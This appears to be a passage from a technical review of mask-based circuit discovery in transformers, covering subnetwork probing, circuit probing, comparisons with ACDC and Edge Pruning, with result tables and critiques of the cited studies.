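| Removed | Share of masked weights | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
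|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned set of weights | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Learned set of neurons | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Unlike the learned neurons, the learned weights are specific to the target facts. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that each neuron helps represent several things, so removing one damages unrelated facts. The effect of removing the weights also held for 20 other phrasings of the prompts and for larger versions of GPT-2.

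Every part of the loss is necessary. Without the term for preserving other facts, perplexity on them rose by about 1,700, because suppressing all facts is the easiest way to suppress a few. Without the suppression term, the model predicted the target facts slightly better than before.

The word "knowledge" calls for some caution, though. Before any removal, GPT-2 small ranked the right answer about 45th on average among possible next words, so it had learned these facts only weakly. The attention and MLP blocks in the upper half of the model also have about 42 million weights, and 1.4% of them is about 600,000, which is a lot for a dozen or so facts.

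Bayazit and colleagues also tested whether further training could restore the knowledge. They removed the weights for facts relevant to 363 questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and then fine-tuned the model. When they trained only an output layer, accuracy on those questions dropped by 14.4 points, compared with 3.2 points after removing random weights. With full fine-tuning, it dropped by 3.6 points, so the model recovered most of the lost accuracy.

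### Different masks for the same facts

Two runs with different random seeds produced very different sets of weights for the same facts. Their intersection over union was only 3% to 4%, above the roughly 0.7% expected by chance at this density but far below the 93% that Csordás and colleagues found.

Removing three such sets together raised perplexity on the target facts by 1,984, compared with 379 for one set alone. Removing only the weights common to all three, about 0.1% of the total, raised it by 8. Each mask therefore gave one of many ways to disrupt the facts and left in place other weights that contribute to them. Masks trained to preserve a behaviour can vary just as much, even though preserving a behaviour might be expected to constrain a mask more than disrupting it does. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained masks to adapt a small vision-language model to new tasks and found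 that five seeds gave similar performance and overall sparsity but selected different weights.

It is hard to say which of these masks is right, because nobody knows where a language model stores a given fact. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from models, points out that grading one localisation method against another is circular, since this measures only whether they agree. It also cites earlier findings that targeting weights chosen by a localisation method does not explain why editing or removing knowledge succeeds.

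One response is to test each mask more strictly. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) adapts the method of Bayazit and colleagues to attention heads and MLP neurons, with a mask for a single fact in a single task, such as answering a multiple-choice question. Removing the selected components must reduce the probability of the right answer to chance, which is 0.25 with four options and 0.5 with two. Restoring them on a corrupted prompt must bring the right answer back, which rules out components whose removal merely breaks the model. Intervening on them must not affect other facts or the same fact in other tasks.

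### Speech models and safety behaviour

By 2026 researchers were applying masks on weights to much larger models and to models of speech. *SafeSeek*, by Yu and colleagues, looks for safety-related circuits in two language models with 8 billion parameters each. A gate can cover a single weight, a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer, and the unit can differ between parts of the model, for example heads for attention and neurons for the MLP blocks. The objective adds the KL divergence from the full model to an $L_1$ penalty on the gates. The resulting circuits contained at most about 3% of the heads and less than 1% of the neurons. Yu and colleagues test them both in isolation and by removal. They also report that leaving a safety circuit unchanged during later fine-tuning helped the model stay safe.

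Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, trained masks over both weights and edges in HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two models that turn recorded speech into vectors. These models don't predict words, so the researchers added a one-layer classifier for each task. They compared the masked model with the unmasked one and with a randomly initialised model that they masked in the same way. Here are the test accuracies for Wav2Vec 2.0, in per cent:

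| Task | Unmasked | Masked | Random model, masked | Weights kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 55.3 | 85.6 | 74.3 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Consonants | 48.1 | 81.2 | 57.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Keywords | 89.8 | 94.1 | 78.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Emotions | 59.6 | 64.0 | 58.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Fake speech | 92.0 | 88.7 | 89.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Wei and colleagues argue that the gap between the masked pretrained model and the masked random one shows that pretraining put useful circuits into the weights. The gap is large for consonants and keywords, but there is none for detecting fake speech. On vowels, a masked random network beat the unmasked pretrained model by 19 points. Masking must have added a good deal of ability there, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it may act partly like fine-tuning. The 30-point improvement in the pretrained model therefore can't describe what the model was already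 doing.

### What masks on weights leave out

A mask on weights can show which parts of a component matter but not which components exchange information. Suppose a later component applies a weight matrix $W$ to the sum of two earlier outputs, $y_1+y_2$. Masking the weights gives

$$(m\odot W)(y_1+y_2),$$

which filters both outputs in the same way. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ carry information in the same direction, no choice of $m$ can let one through and block the other. Masks on the edges give $W(m_1y_1+m_2y_2)$, which can separate them. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu and colleagues point out that a component stays connected to all its neighbours after weight masking unless the mask removes every one of its weights. They therefore combined the two kinds of mask in DiscoGP, the method that Wei and colleagues later applied to speech.

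In the speech models, the edge masks turned off most edges from early layers into the queries and keys of later attention heads. To save memory, Wei and colleagues then removed every edge into queries, keys and values that came from more than one layer back. Accuracy on consonants in Wav2Vec 2.0 rose from 81.2% to 83.6%. When they also removed the long-range edges into the MLP blocks, it fell to 35.7%.

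## 2021 to 2023: subnetwork probing, circuit probing and the first comparison with ACDC

Researchers often test what a language model has learned about grammar with a probe. They freeze the model and train a small classifier to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from the model's internal vector for that word. If the classifier succeeds, they conclude that the vectors encode the property. But a linear classifier can miss information that the vectors hold in a more complicated form, while a classifier with a hidden layer may learn the task from little more than the identity of each word. In 2021 Cao and colleagues proposed subnetwork probing, which replaces the hidden layer with a mask on the model's own weights.

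### A probe that only removes weights

They masked the encoder of BERT, the stack of layers above the word embeddings, by setting weights to zero. A small output layer on top turns the final vectors into labels. Training adjusts the gates and the output layer and leaves BERT's weights $\phi$ alone. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{E}_{U}\Big[L\big(f(x;\,\phi\odot z(U,\theta)),\,y\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}P(z_i\neq 0),$$

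where $x$ is a sentence, $y$ its correct labels, $\theta$ the locations of the $d$ hard concrete gates $z$, and $U$ their random noise. BERT doesn't produce grammatical labels, so there is no original output for the masked model to reproduce, and the first term can only reward correct answers.

The sparsity weight $\lambda$ is zero for the first quarter of training, rises linearly to its maximum over the next half, and stays there for the last quarter. Cao and colleagues introduced this schedule to improve the search. It probably helps because a hard concrete gate rarely reopens once closed, and the delay lets the task loss act on every weight before the penalty starts closing gates.

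To compare different kinds of probes, Cao and colleagues counted the bits needed to transmit each probe's parameters. Each gate in a mask takes one bit. BERT's encoder has 72 matrices of 768 by 768 weights, so a mask takes 72 bits with one gate per matrix, about 55,000 with one per neuron, and about 42 million with one per weight. The other probe, an MLP with one hidden layer, has up to 1.2 million real-valued parameters. The number of bits in a real number depends on its range and precision, so they plotted the MLP twice, at 1 bit and at 32 bits per parameter.

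The mask was more accurate than the MLP at every bit budget, even when each MLP parameter counted as only 1 bit. On part-of-speech tagging and parsing, the mask did well with 72 bits, whereas the MLP's accuracy fell sharply at about 20,000 bits. These counts leave out the output layer, which both probes share and which has thousands of real-valued weights. Training therefore adds more than 72 bits, but the extra amount is the same for both probes.

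### Controls with reset weights

A good probe should do well on a trained model and badly on a random one. Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the training on a BERT whose encoder they had reset to random weights, and on one whose word embeddings they had also reset. The tasks were tagging parts of speech, dependency parsing (finding which word each word depends on, and how) and recognising names of people, places and organisations. The masks here had one gate per neuron. The table includes ordinary fine-tuning for comparison. All scores are out of 100.

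| Model | Method | Parts of speech | Parsing | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Mask | 93.39 | 86.86 | 87.94 |
| | MLP | 90.25 | 76.65 | 84.80 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.69 | 89.93 | 93.68 |
| Encoder reset | Mask | 87.53 | 54.31 | 68.09 |
| | MLP | 86.53 | 54.09 | 69.35 |
| | Fine-tuning | 86.47 | 79.10 | 81.80 |
| Everything reset | Mask | 71.53 | 39.84 | 30.83 |
| | MLP | 69.16 | 42.81 | 53.25 |
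| | Fine-tuning | 84.42 | 74.48 | 70.08 |

The result is clearest for parsing, where the mask scores 10 points higher than the MLP on the pretrained model and about the same as the MLP on the model with a reset encoder. This means that a much larger share of the mask's score than of the MLP's reflects what the encoder learned in pretraining.

Cao and colleagues also conclude that the mask learns much less than the MLP on random models, for both parsing and names. Their numbers support this only for names with everything reset, where the gap is 22 points. In the other three comparisons, the probes score within 3 points of each other, and the mask scores slightly higher in one. The mask's main advantage is that it finds more in the trained model.

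Part-of-speech tagging is a weaker test. The mask still reaches 87.53 with a random encoder, because the intact embeddings identify the word and most words have one usual tag. Only about six points of the score depend on what the encoder has learned. When everything is reset, the mask does slightly better than the MLP.

The result also depends on the penalty. At the strongest setting, 125 times the default, the mask tagged parts of speech better on the model with a reset encoder (86.10) than on the pretrained one (84.86). At 25 times the default, the score for names fell from 87.94 to 72.26, while the parsing score fell by less than 4 points.

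The masks also show where in BERT each ability is. For each task, Cao and colleagues raised the penalty as far as they could while keeping the score within 10% of fine-tuning, then counted the surviving attention weights in each layer. The weights for parts of speech were in the lowest layers, with parsing higher and names highest. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training a classifier on each layer. In the model with a reset encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers, so the order comes from BERT's training.

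### Looking for the parts of a task

A network can solve a task that combines simpler ones without computing the parts separately. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used masks to test whether networks do compute them separately. In one of its tasks, a network sees four images, each with two shapes. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the network must pick the image that differs. It could detect "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the answers, or it could learn a single template for images with both properties.

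They trained a network on the full task, froze it, and trained a mask for each property on a version of the task in which only that property matters. They trained the masks with continuous sparsification, which uses a noise-free sigmoid that sharpens during training. They then tested the "inside" mask on two sets of puzzles. In the first set, the odd image breaks the rule only because neither shape is inside the other; in the second, only because the shapes don't touch. If the network computes the properties separately, the network with only the weights the mask selects should do better on the first set, and the network with those weights removed should do better on the second.

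The result for the remaining network is stronger evidence than the result for the masked network. Training on "inside" puzzles rewards a mask for ignoring whether the shapes touch, but nothing in the training rewarded leaving the other weights able to tell whether they do.

The experiments covered two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, and a four-layer BERT trained on similar puzzles about grammar. Lepori and colleagues trained three networks per task and three masks per property. Most differences were in the direction expected if the networks computed the properties separately, though the separation was rarely complete. In a ResNet-50 trained to combine "touching" with the number of shapes, the weights for "touching" formed a small separate group, but the weights for number were diffuse.

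They also ran the procedure on randomly initialised networks. Three of the ResNet-50 results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those of the random networks, so these three are not evidence that training produced any separation. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in the language model but not in the image classifiers.

The researcher has to name the properties in advance. Lepori and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method, and it also applies to probing in general.

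### Circuit probing

Training a mask on a subtask still means training it to give answers. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) removed that step. In circuit probing, the researcher guesses a variable the model might compute on the way to its answer, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A mask over the neurons of one attention or MLP block then learns, without an output layer, to make the block's output vectors group by that variable.

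Let $v_i$ be the masked block's output for example $i$, and $y_i$ the value of the variable. The objective, called a soft nearest neighbours loss, is

$$-\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{\cos(v_i,v_j)}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\cos(v_i,v_k)}}+\lambda\sum_n m_n ,$$

where $b$ is the number of examples in a batch, $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $m_n$ are the gates. Suppose half the sentences have singular subjects and half plural. If the block's outputs are all alike, the fraction is about 0.5. If all the singular outputs point one way and all the plural ones the opposite way, it is about $e/(e+e^{-1})=0.88$.

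The researcher then runs two tests. The first is to store one randomly chosen output vector for each value of the variable and classify new examples by the nearest stored vector. The second is to invert the mask to remove the circuit and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

The first experiment used a one-layer transformer trained to compute $a^2-b^2$ modulo 113, which the model could also compute as $(a+b)(a-b)$. The masks recovered $a^2$ and $-b^2$ with 99% accuracy, and removing either circuit reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to less than 1%. For $a+b$ and $a-b$, accuracy was 1% and the masks were empty, because the penalty closed every gate when keeping them open did not help. Consistent with this, $a^2$ was easier to learn and $a+b$ harder when training started from this model instead of from random weights. The two circuits were large, though, each containing about 53%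 of the block's parameters.

A second experiment showed that a damaging ablation doesn't prove that a mask found the variable the researcher was looking for, so the clustering test has to come first. The model learned $a^2+b$ modulo 113, which needs $a^2$ but not $b^2$. Linear probes decoded both squares with 100% accuracy, because identifying $b$ is enough to determine $b^2$. Circuit probing decoded $b^2$ with only 54.9% accuracy. Chance is 50%, since two numbers such as 5 and 108 have the same square modulo 113, and a block that only identifies numbers will match whichever of the two was stored. But removing the supposed circuit for $b^2$ still destroyed the model's performance.

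The same model learned its training examples long before it could handle new ones. Its accuracy on new examples became nearly perfect only by epoch 17,500, but circuit probing's accuracy in decoding $a^2$ rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000. According to the linear probes, $a^2$ was present almost from the start.

In a third experiment, one model learned two tasks that both need the variable $a$ modulo 29, and each task also needs a variable of its own. Removing the circuit for the shared variable left accuracy below 4% on both tasks. The circuits for the two unshared variables differed in only one weight matrix, so Lepori and colleagues removed only the weights there. Even so, each removal at least halved accuracy on the other task. Removing the circuit for the first task's own variable left accuracy at 3.2% on that task and 28.1% on the other, and removing the one for the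 second task's own variable left it at 4.8% on that task and 48% on the other.

They then applied the method to GPT-2 small, on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are". They looked for circuits that compute whether the subject is singular or plural and, in a related task, whether the noun that "themselves" refers to is singular or plural. The clearest effect came from the circuit in the attention block of layer 6. Removing it made the model much worse at choosing the right form, including on sentences with more distracting nouns than those used in training. Removing the same number of random neurons outside the circuit did no harm. In GPT-2 medium, they found a circuit for "themselves" but none for verbs.

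Removing a circuit is informative only if its neurons do nothing else, which Lepori and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely to be fully true. The method also can't replace one value of a variable with another, because nobody knows how several circuits in a block combine into its output. They also warn that a failed search doesn't show that a model lacks a computation.

### Masks that improve on the model

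Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, used subnetwork probing to test whether part of a model could do better than the whole model at a task the whole model fails. They trained a small transformer from scratch, once to translate English into Japanese and once to turn English sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". The test sentences put such phrases after the indirect object ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or after the subject ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). The table shows the percentage of outputs that were exactly right, averaged over three runs.

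| Task | Phrase modifies | Whole model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0 | 91.4 |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| Logical formulas | Indirect object | 55.3 | 91.2 |
| Logical formulas | Subject | 0.1 | 12.4 |

Kumon and Yanaka take the good results to mean that some part of the trained model already implements an algorithm for the new sentences. But they trained the masks on sentences of exactly the new kind, which were absent from the model's training data. The masks kept roughly 50% to 70% of the weights, and with a gate for each weight, they could store a lot of information about these sentences. The improvement from 0% to 57%, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs, could therefore come partly from what was learned while training the masks. Kumon and Yanaka also cite the low complexity of subnetwork probing as a reason to trust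 the masks, but masks with a gate for each weight are the most complex kind that Cao and colleagues compared.

Kumon and Yanaka also tested how the masked model works by erasing chosen linear features from its vectors, layer by layer. Erasing all information about how words group into phrases reduced accuracy on indirect objects to almost zero. Erasing only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects reduced accuracy much less. A model that follows the grammar should fail without that information, so they conclude that the masked model partly relies on something other than grammar. In translation, it had learned that other method by about epoch 200 of 500, while its use of grammar developed more slowly.

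### Adapting the mask for circuit discovery

Subnetwork probing tests whether a model contains a property, not which components produce a behaviour, so Conmy and colleagues made three changes to compare it with ACDC, their greedy circuit search. They dropped the probe's output layer, since a language model already predicts words. They replaced the loss on correct labels with the KL divergence from the full model, or with the same task score that ACDC used. They masked activations instead of weights, blending each node's normal output with its output on the corrupted input, or with zero for zero ablation. After training, they rounded each mask value to 0 or 1. They kept the learning rate constant and tried more than 30 penalty strengths between 0.01 and 250, each of which could give a different circuit.

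Subnetwork probing masks nodes, so every later component receives the same blend of a node's original and replacement activations. To get a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues included every edge between two kept nodes. ACDC can drop an unimportant edge between two important heads, but a node mask cannot.

They adapted the head importance score of Michel and colleagues in a similar way. They replaced a head's whole output with the difference between its normal and corrupted outputs, multiplied this difference by the gradient of the task score, and took the absolute value. They applied this to queries, keys, values and MLP outputs, normalised the scores within each layer, and kept the top $k$.

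The comparison uses a circuit that researchers found by hand as the right answer. For each setting of a method, the true-positive rate is the share of the hand-found circuit's edges that the method keeps, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over many settings gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for choosing edges at random.

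The scores also depend on how the points are joined, and Conmy and colleagues used the most pessimistic curve that fits them. Suppose a method gives a single circuit with 60% of the right edges and 10% of the wrong ones. Straight lines from that point to the corners would give an area of 0.75, but the pessimistic curve, which rises in steps, gives 0.54. Methods that return only a few different circuits therefore score lower, and a score below 0.5 doesn't mean that a method did worse than chance.

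### The scores by task and ablation

The table gives the areas for edges on three language tasks: the John-and-Mary task (IOI), the greater-than task and docstring. In docstring, a four-layer attention-only model predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

| Ablation and objective | Task | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange, KL | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
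| | Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| | IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Interchange, task score | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| | Greater-than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| | IOI | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Zero, KL | Docstring | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| | Greater-than | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| | IOI | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |

Bhaskar and colleagues left the earlier pruning methods out of their 2024 experiments because Conmy and colleagues had found them "to perform much worse than ACDC". Subnetwork probing performs much worse than ACDC only with zero ablation. With interchange ablation and KL divergence, the setting Conmy and colleagues recommend, ACDC leads by 0.045 to 0.047 on each task. When the methods optimise the task score instead, subnetwork probing beats ACDC by 0.35 on greater-than and 0.12 on IOI.

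Comparing methods by the edges they choose also puts a mask on nodes at a disadvantage, so Conmy and colleagues scored the choice of nodes separately. With KL divergence and interchange ablation, ACDC led by 0.022 on docstring, 0.063 on greater-than and 0.038 on IOI. With the task score, subnetwork probing came first on all three. Conmy and colleagues describe the evidence on which of the two methods is better as mixed.

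The claim fits head importance scores better, since ACDC leads them by 0.08 to 0.18 with KL divergence and interchange ablation. But on docstring and greater-than, those scores are identical to three decimals under zero and interchange ablation, which is odd because the two formulas differ. The two sets of runs may have used the same scores by mistake, in which case we can learn little from the table about how the method depends on ablation.

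Conmy and colleagues ran a second comparison that didn't need a hand-found circuit. The task was induction, in which a model that has seen "Dursley" earlier in a text completes "Durs" with "ley". The model had two attention layers and 305 edges. They plotted each circuit's KL divergence against its number of edges, and ACDC had a slight advantage for circuits with more than 20 edges.

Conmy and colleagues also scrambled the network's weights and asked each method for a circuit that would reproduce the original network's behaviour. As with Cao and colleagues' resets, no such circuit should exist. All the methods did much better on the trained network. But with zero ablation, the head importance scores and subnetwork probing also made progress on the scrambled one, and subnetwork probing made some progress with interchange ablation too. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are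 somewhat more likely to find circuits that aren't there. This is a more serious objection to masks than the small differences in the table.

### Hand-found circuits as a yardstick

Other researchers adopted this set-up. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), for instance, uses it to compare a new method with subnetwork probing and head importance scores. The set-up has several weaknesses, most of which Conmy and colleagues acknowledge.

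The original researchers described their circuits mostly as groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues had to turn the descriptions into lists of edges. For IOI, they connected every head in one group to every head in the next and included all the links between these heads and the MLP blocks. That gave 1,041 edges, many of which nobody had tested. For greater-than, the connections into the queries of the middle-layer heads would have made up more than half of the published circuit, so they kept only those from the early MLP blocks, which left 262 edges in the circuit.

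The docstring circuit shows that such a list can be far from a working circuit. It has 37 edges, and its discoverers had no software to test it edge by edge. When Conmy and colleagues ran it, the logit difference was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it gave a wrong variable name a higher logit than the correct one. One of ACDC's circuits, with 98 edges, had a logit difference of 0.32 and a lower KL divergence (0.67 against 1.1). The ROC score counts every edge in this circuit that is not among the 37 as an error. ACDC also found a head that the discoverers had left out of their original set of eight and later added themselves to improve the circuit.

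A method can also miss part of a hand-found circuit because of its objective. The IOI circuit contains "negative name-mover heads", which lower the score of the right answer. Keeping them doesn't help maximise the logit difference, and ACDC never found them with that objective. With KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also included heads the original study hadn't reported.

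The area under the curve can also be high for a method that selects far too many edges, because almost all edges lie outside the circuit. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges outside the IOI circuit, so a false-positive rate of only 10% means about 3,200 wrong edges, three times as many as the circuit contains.

The correct circuit is known with certainty only for the two compiled transformers, one that reverses lists and one that computes proportions. With zero ablation, subnetwork probing matched ACDC's perfect scores on both when scored on nodes. When scored on edges, it got 0.80 on the list-reversing transformer and 0.83 on the other, probably because it has to keep every edge between the nodes it selects.

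## 2024: Edge Pruning, masks on the connections between components

Subnetwork probing masks whole components, so it can't keep some of the edges leaving a head and remove others. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 of these edges. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues published in June 2024, gives each edge its own mask. As in earlier work, the model's weights stay frozen, the masks are hard concrete gates, and a penalty pushes them shut. But masks on edges don't fit into an ordinary transformer, so the researchers first had to change how the model passes information between its components.

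### A separate input for every component

With masks on edges, one later head may need the clean output of an early MLP block while another needs the corrupted output. An ordinary residual stream keeps a single running total, which can't supply both, so each component needs its own residual stream.

Bhaskar and colleagues replace the running total with a list that keeps the output of every earlier component separate. This is the disentangled residual stream, an idea from earlier work on transformers that people can translate into readable programs. Each component builds its own input from the list:

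$$h_i=\sum_{j}\big[\tilde y_j+z_{ji}\,(y_j-\tilde y_j)\big],\qquad y_i=f_i(h_i).$$

Here $z_{ji}$ is the mask on the edge from $j$ to $i$, and the sum runs over the initial vector $y_0$ and the outputs of all components upstream of $i$. The bracket mixes the clean and corrupted values in the proportions $z_{ji}$ and $1-z_{ji}$. The clean value $y_j$ depends on the masks because component $j$ computes it from its own partly masked input. The corrupted value $\tilde y_j$ doesn't depend on them, since it comes from running the unmodified model on the corrupted prompt. With every mask at 1, the model computes exactly what the unmodified model does.

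In a simplified example, a component has three incoming edges, from the initial embedding, an early head and an early MLP block. Each output is a single number, and the component outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise.

| Edge from | Clean value | Corrupted value | Mask | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1 |
| Head | 3 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 2.6 |
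| MLP block | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 |

The masked input is 4.4, and the full model's would be 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5. Suppose the loss is the square of the difference between them, as a stand-in for the KL divergence. Its slope with respect to each mask is $2\times(4.4-4.5)$ times the difference between the clean and corrupted values, which gives −0.8 for the head, +0.1 for the MLP block and 0 for the embedding. Gradient descent on this loss raises the head's mask and lowers the MLP block's. The embedding has the same value on both prompts, so its mask doesn't affect the loss, and the penalty alone pushes it toward 0.

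Rounding the masks at 0.5 keeps only the head's edge, so the input becomes 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 and the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5. With soft masks, the head's contribution was 0.4 too low and the MLP block's was 0.3 too high, so the two errors nearly cancelled. After rounding, the head's contribution is exact, but the MLP block's is 0.5 too high, with nothing to offset it. Keeping the MLP block's edge as well would make the input exactly 4.5, but the circuit would then have two edges.

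If a second component reads the same three outputs but keeps only the edge from the MLP block, its input is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The first component receives 5 from the same sources. In the ordinary model, both would receive 4.5.

The separate inputs take a lot of memory. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 25 successive states, one before each attention or MLP block and one at the end. With edge masks, each head needs separate sums for its query, key and value, and the model computes 445 inputs for every token, the last of which is a sum of 157 vectors. Wei and colleagues, who also used edge masks in their speech study, found that models as small as HuBERT and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 did not fit on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory when the edge masks were on.

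### Training the masks

The main part of the loss is the KL divergence between the full model's distribution over next words on the clean prompt and the masked model's. This term doesn't use the correct answer, so it penalizes a mask even for improving on the full model's predictions. The other part is a penalty that makes the share of closed edges follow a target that rises during training. The strength of this penalty is adjusted during training, somewhat as in DiffMask.

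The gates follow Louizos and colleagues, with one difference in the published formula:

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\tfrac{u}{1-u}+\log\alpha\right),\qquad \tfrac1\beta=\tfrac23 .$$

The printed formula multiplies the noise by 2/3, whereas Louizos and colleagues divide it by 2/3. This is probably a notation error, but it would affect anyone who implements the formula as printed. At a location of zero, the original gate is exactly 0 or 1 in 34% of samples, compared with only 5% for the printed one. Most samples of the printed gate would fall in the middle, which the hard concrete gate is supposed to prevent.

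Bhaskar and colleagues first trained edge masks alone and found that the runs tended to end at low sparsity. They then added a second set of masks, one per node, and multiplied the two:

$$\tilde z_{ji}=z_{ji}\,z_j .$$

An edge is open only if its own mask and the node mask of its source are both open. Closing the node mask of a first-layer head removes all 409 of its outgoing edges at once. In the toy example, closing the head's node mask changes the first component's input from 5 to 1 and leaves the second component's at 0.5. Node masks probably also get a clearer training signal than edge masks, because the gradient for each one adds up the effects of all the node's outgoing edges, while a single edge among thousands barely changes the output.

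The paper is not quite consistent about which masks the penalty covers. The main text says it covers only the edge masks, because node masks can only remove edges. But the KL divergence mostly rewards keeping components, so without a penalty there would be little pressure on the node masks to close. The list of settings includes a sparsity target for nodes, between 0.68 and 0.72 in the GPT-2 experiments, so those runs probably penalised the node masks too.

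Training on GPT-2 small takes 3,000 steps with 32 prompts each. The sparsity target starts at zero and rises over the first 2,500 steps. The learning rate of 0.8 is very large for the Adam optimiser, but a gate's location has to move several units for an open gate to shut.

After training, the soft masks have to be turned into a list of edges. A fixed threshold such as 0.5 could keep many more or many fewer edges than the soft masks add up to. Bhaskar and colleagues instead use the average mask value as the share of edges to keep, then search for a threshold that keeps that share. Suppose ten masks end at 1, 0.9, 0.45, 0.35, 0.3 and five zeros. Their average is 0.3, so the circuit should have three edges, which any threshold between 0.35 and 0.45 gives. A threshold of 0.5 would keep only two. The thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8, so a fair number of masks must have stopped well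 short of 0 and 1. A researcher can also choose the threshold to get a circuit of a particular size. No threshold can separate masks with equal values, such as the two on the OR gate's inputs.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Earlier studies mostly tested a circuit on the same prompts they had used to find it. Bhaskar and colleagues used separate prompts for training and testing, so that a circuit couldn't score well by fitting peculiarities of a few examples. For IOI, they trained on 200 prompts from 30 sentence templates and tested on 36,084. They also ran the easier single-template version that Conmy and colleagues had used. The greater-than task had 150 training prompts and 12,240 test prompts, and the pronoun task had 150 and 378. All removed edges carried values from a corrupted prompt.

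Edge Pruning's advantage over ACDC and EAP was larger on harder tasks. On single-template IOI and pronouns, all three methods found circuits with low KL divergence, and Edge Pruning was ahead only at high sparsity. On greater-than and IOI with 30 templates, Edge Pruning found clearly more faithful circuits, and its lead grew as the circuits got smaller. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that a single template, or a choice between "he" and "she", is simple enough for ACDC's one-edge-at-a-time tests and EAP's linear estimates to work well.

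On IOI with 30 templates, Edge Pruning's circuit at 98.8% sparsity (about 390 edges) was as faithful as ACDC's at 96.8% (about 1,040 edges) and did the task equally well. At the highest sparsities, ACDC's circuits had a KL divergence above 0.69, which is worse than choosing between the two names at random. On greater-than, EAP did better than ACDC and still found a respectable circuit at 99.5% sparsity.

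KL divergence favours Edge Pruning, which trains on it, and plain EAP can't use it. But Edge Pruning also found the best circuits on measures it didn't train on. Its circuits had the highest logit difference on IOI and pronouns, and the largest gap in probability between valid and invalid years on greater-than. A model can score well on the last measure by always answering 99, so the researchers added a stricter version that compares only the ten years above the start year with the ten below it, and Edge Pruning's circuits scored best on that too.

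Two of the smallest circuits lost performance at extreme sparsity. The greater-than circuit, with 99.77% sparsity (about 75 edges), had a KL divergence of 0.40. The pronoun circuit, with about 68 edges, had a KL divergence of 0.49, chose the right pronoun on 55% of prompts, and agreed with the full model on 64%. Bhaskar and colleagues drew these circuits in full because the more faithful ones had too many edges to fit in a figure.

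The paper also compares the heads and MLP blocks in its circuits with those that earlier researchers had found by hand. Edge Pruning's circuits matched the hand-found ones slightly better than ACDC's did on IOI and slightly worse on greater-than. In a check on individual edges, every edge that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit.

### Comparisons the study left out

The Edge Pruning paper did not compare its method with EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues had published a few months earlier and which corrects some of EAP's worst errors, so its EAP baseline is a weak stand-in for gradient methods in general. EAP's KL divergence on IOI was over 3, but this may overstate how badly EAP finds the parts that choose between the names. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports a logit difference of 3.13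 for an EAP circuit on IOI at 94% sparsity, against 3.48 for Edge Pruning. An EAP circuit may therefore rank the two names well and still give much of the probability to other words.

A later comparison with EAP-IG was much closer. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores and trained for 1,000 steps. Averaged over three combinations of model and task and over many circuit sizes, the gap between circuit and model on the task score was 0.04, against 0.03 for EAP-IG alone. The pruned circuits reached higher task scores, 1.75 against 1.59 on a scale where the full model is at 1, but a circuit that scores higher than the model doesn't necessarily explain it better.

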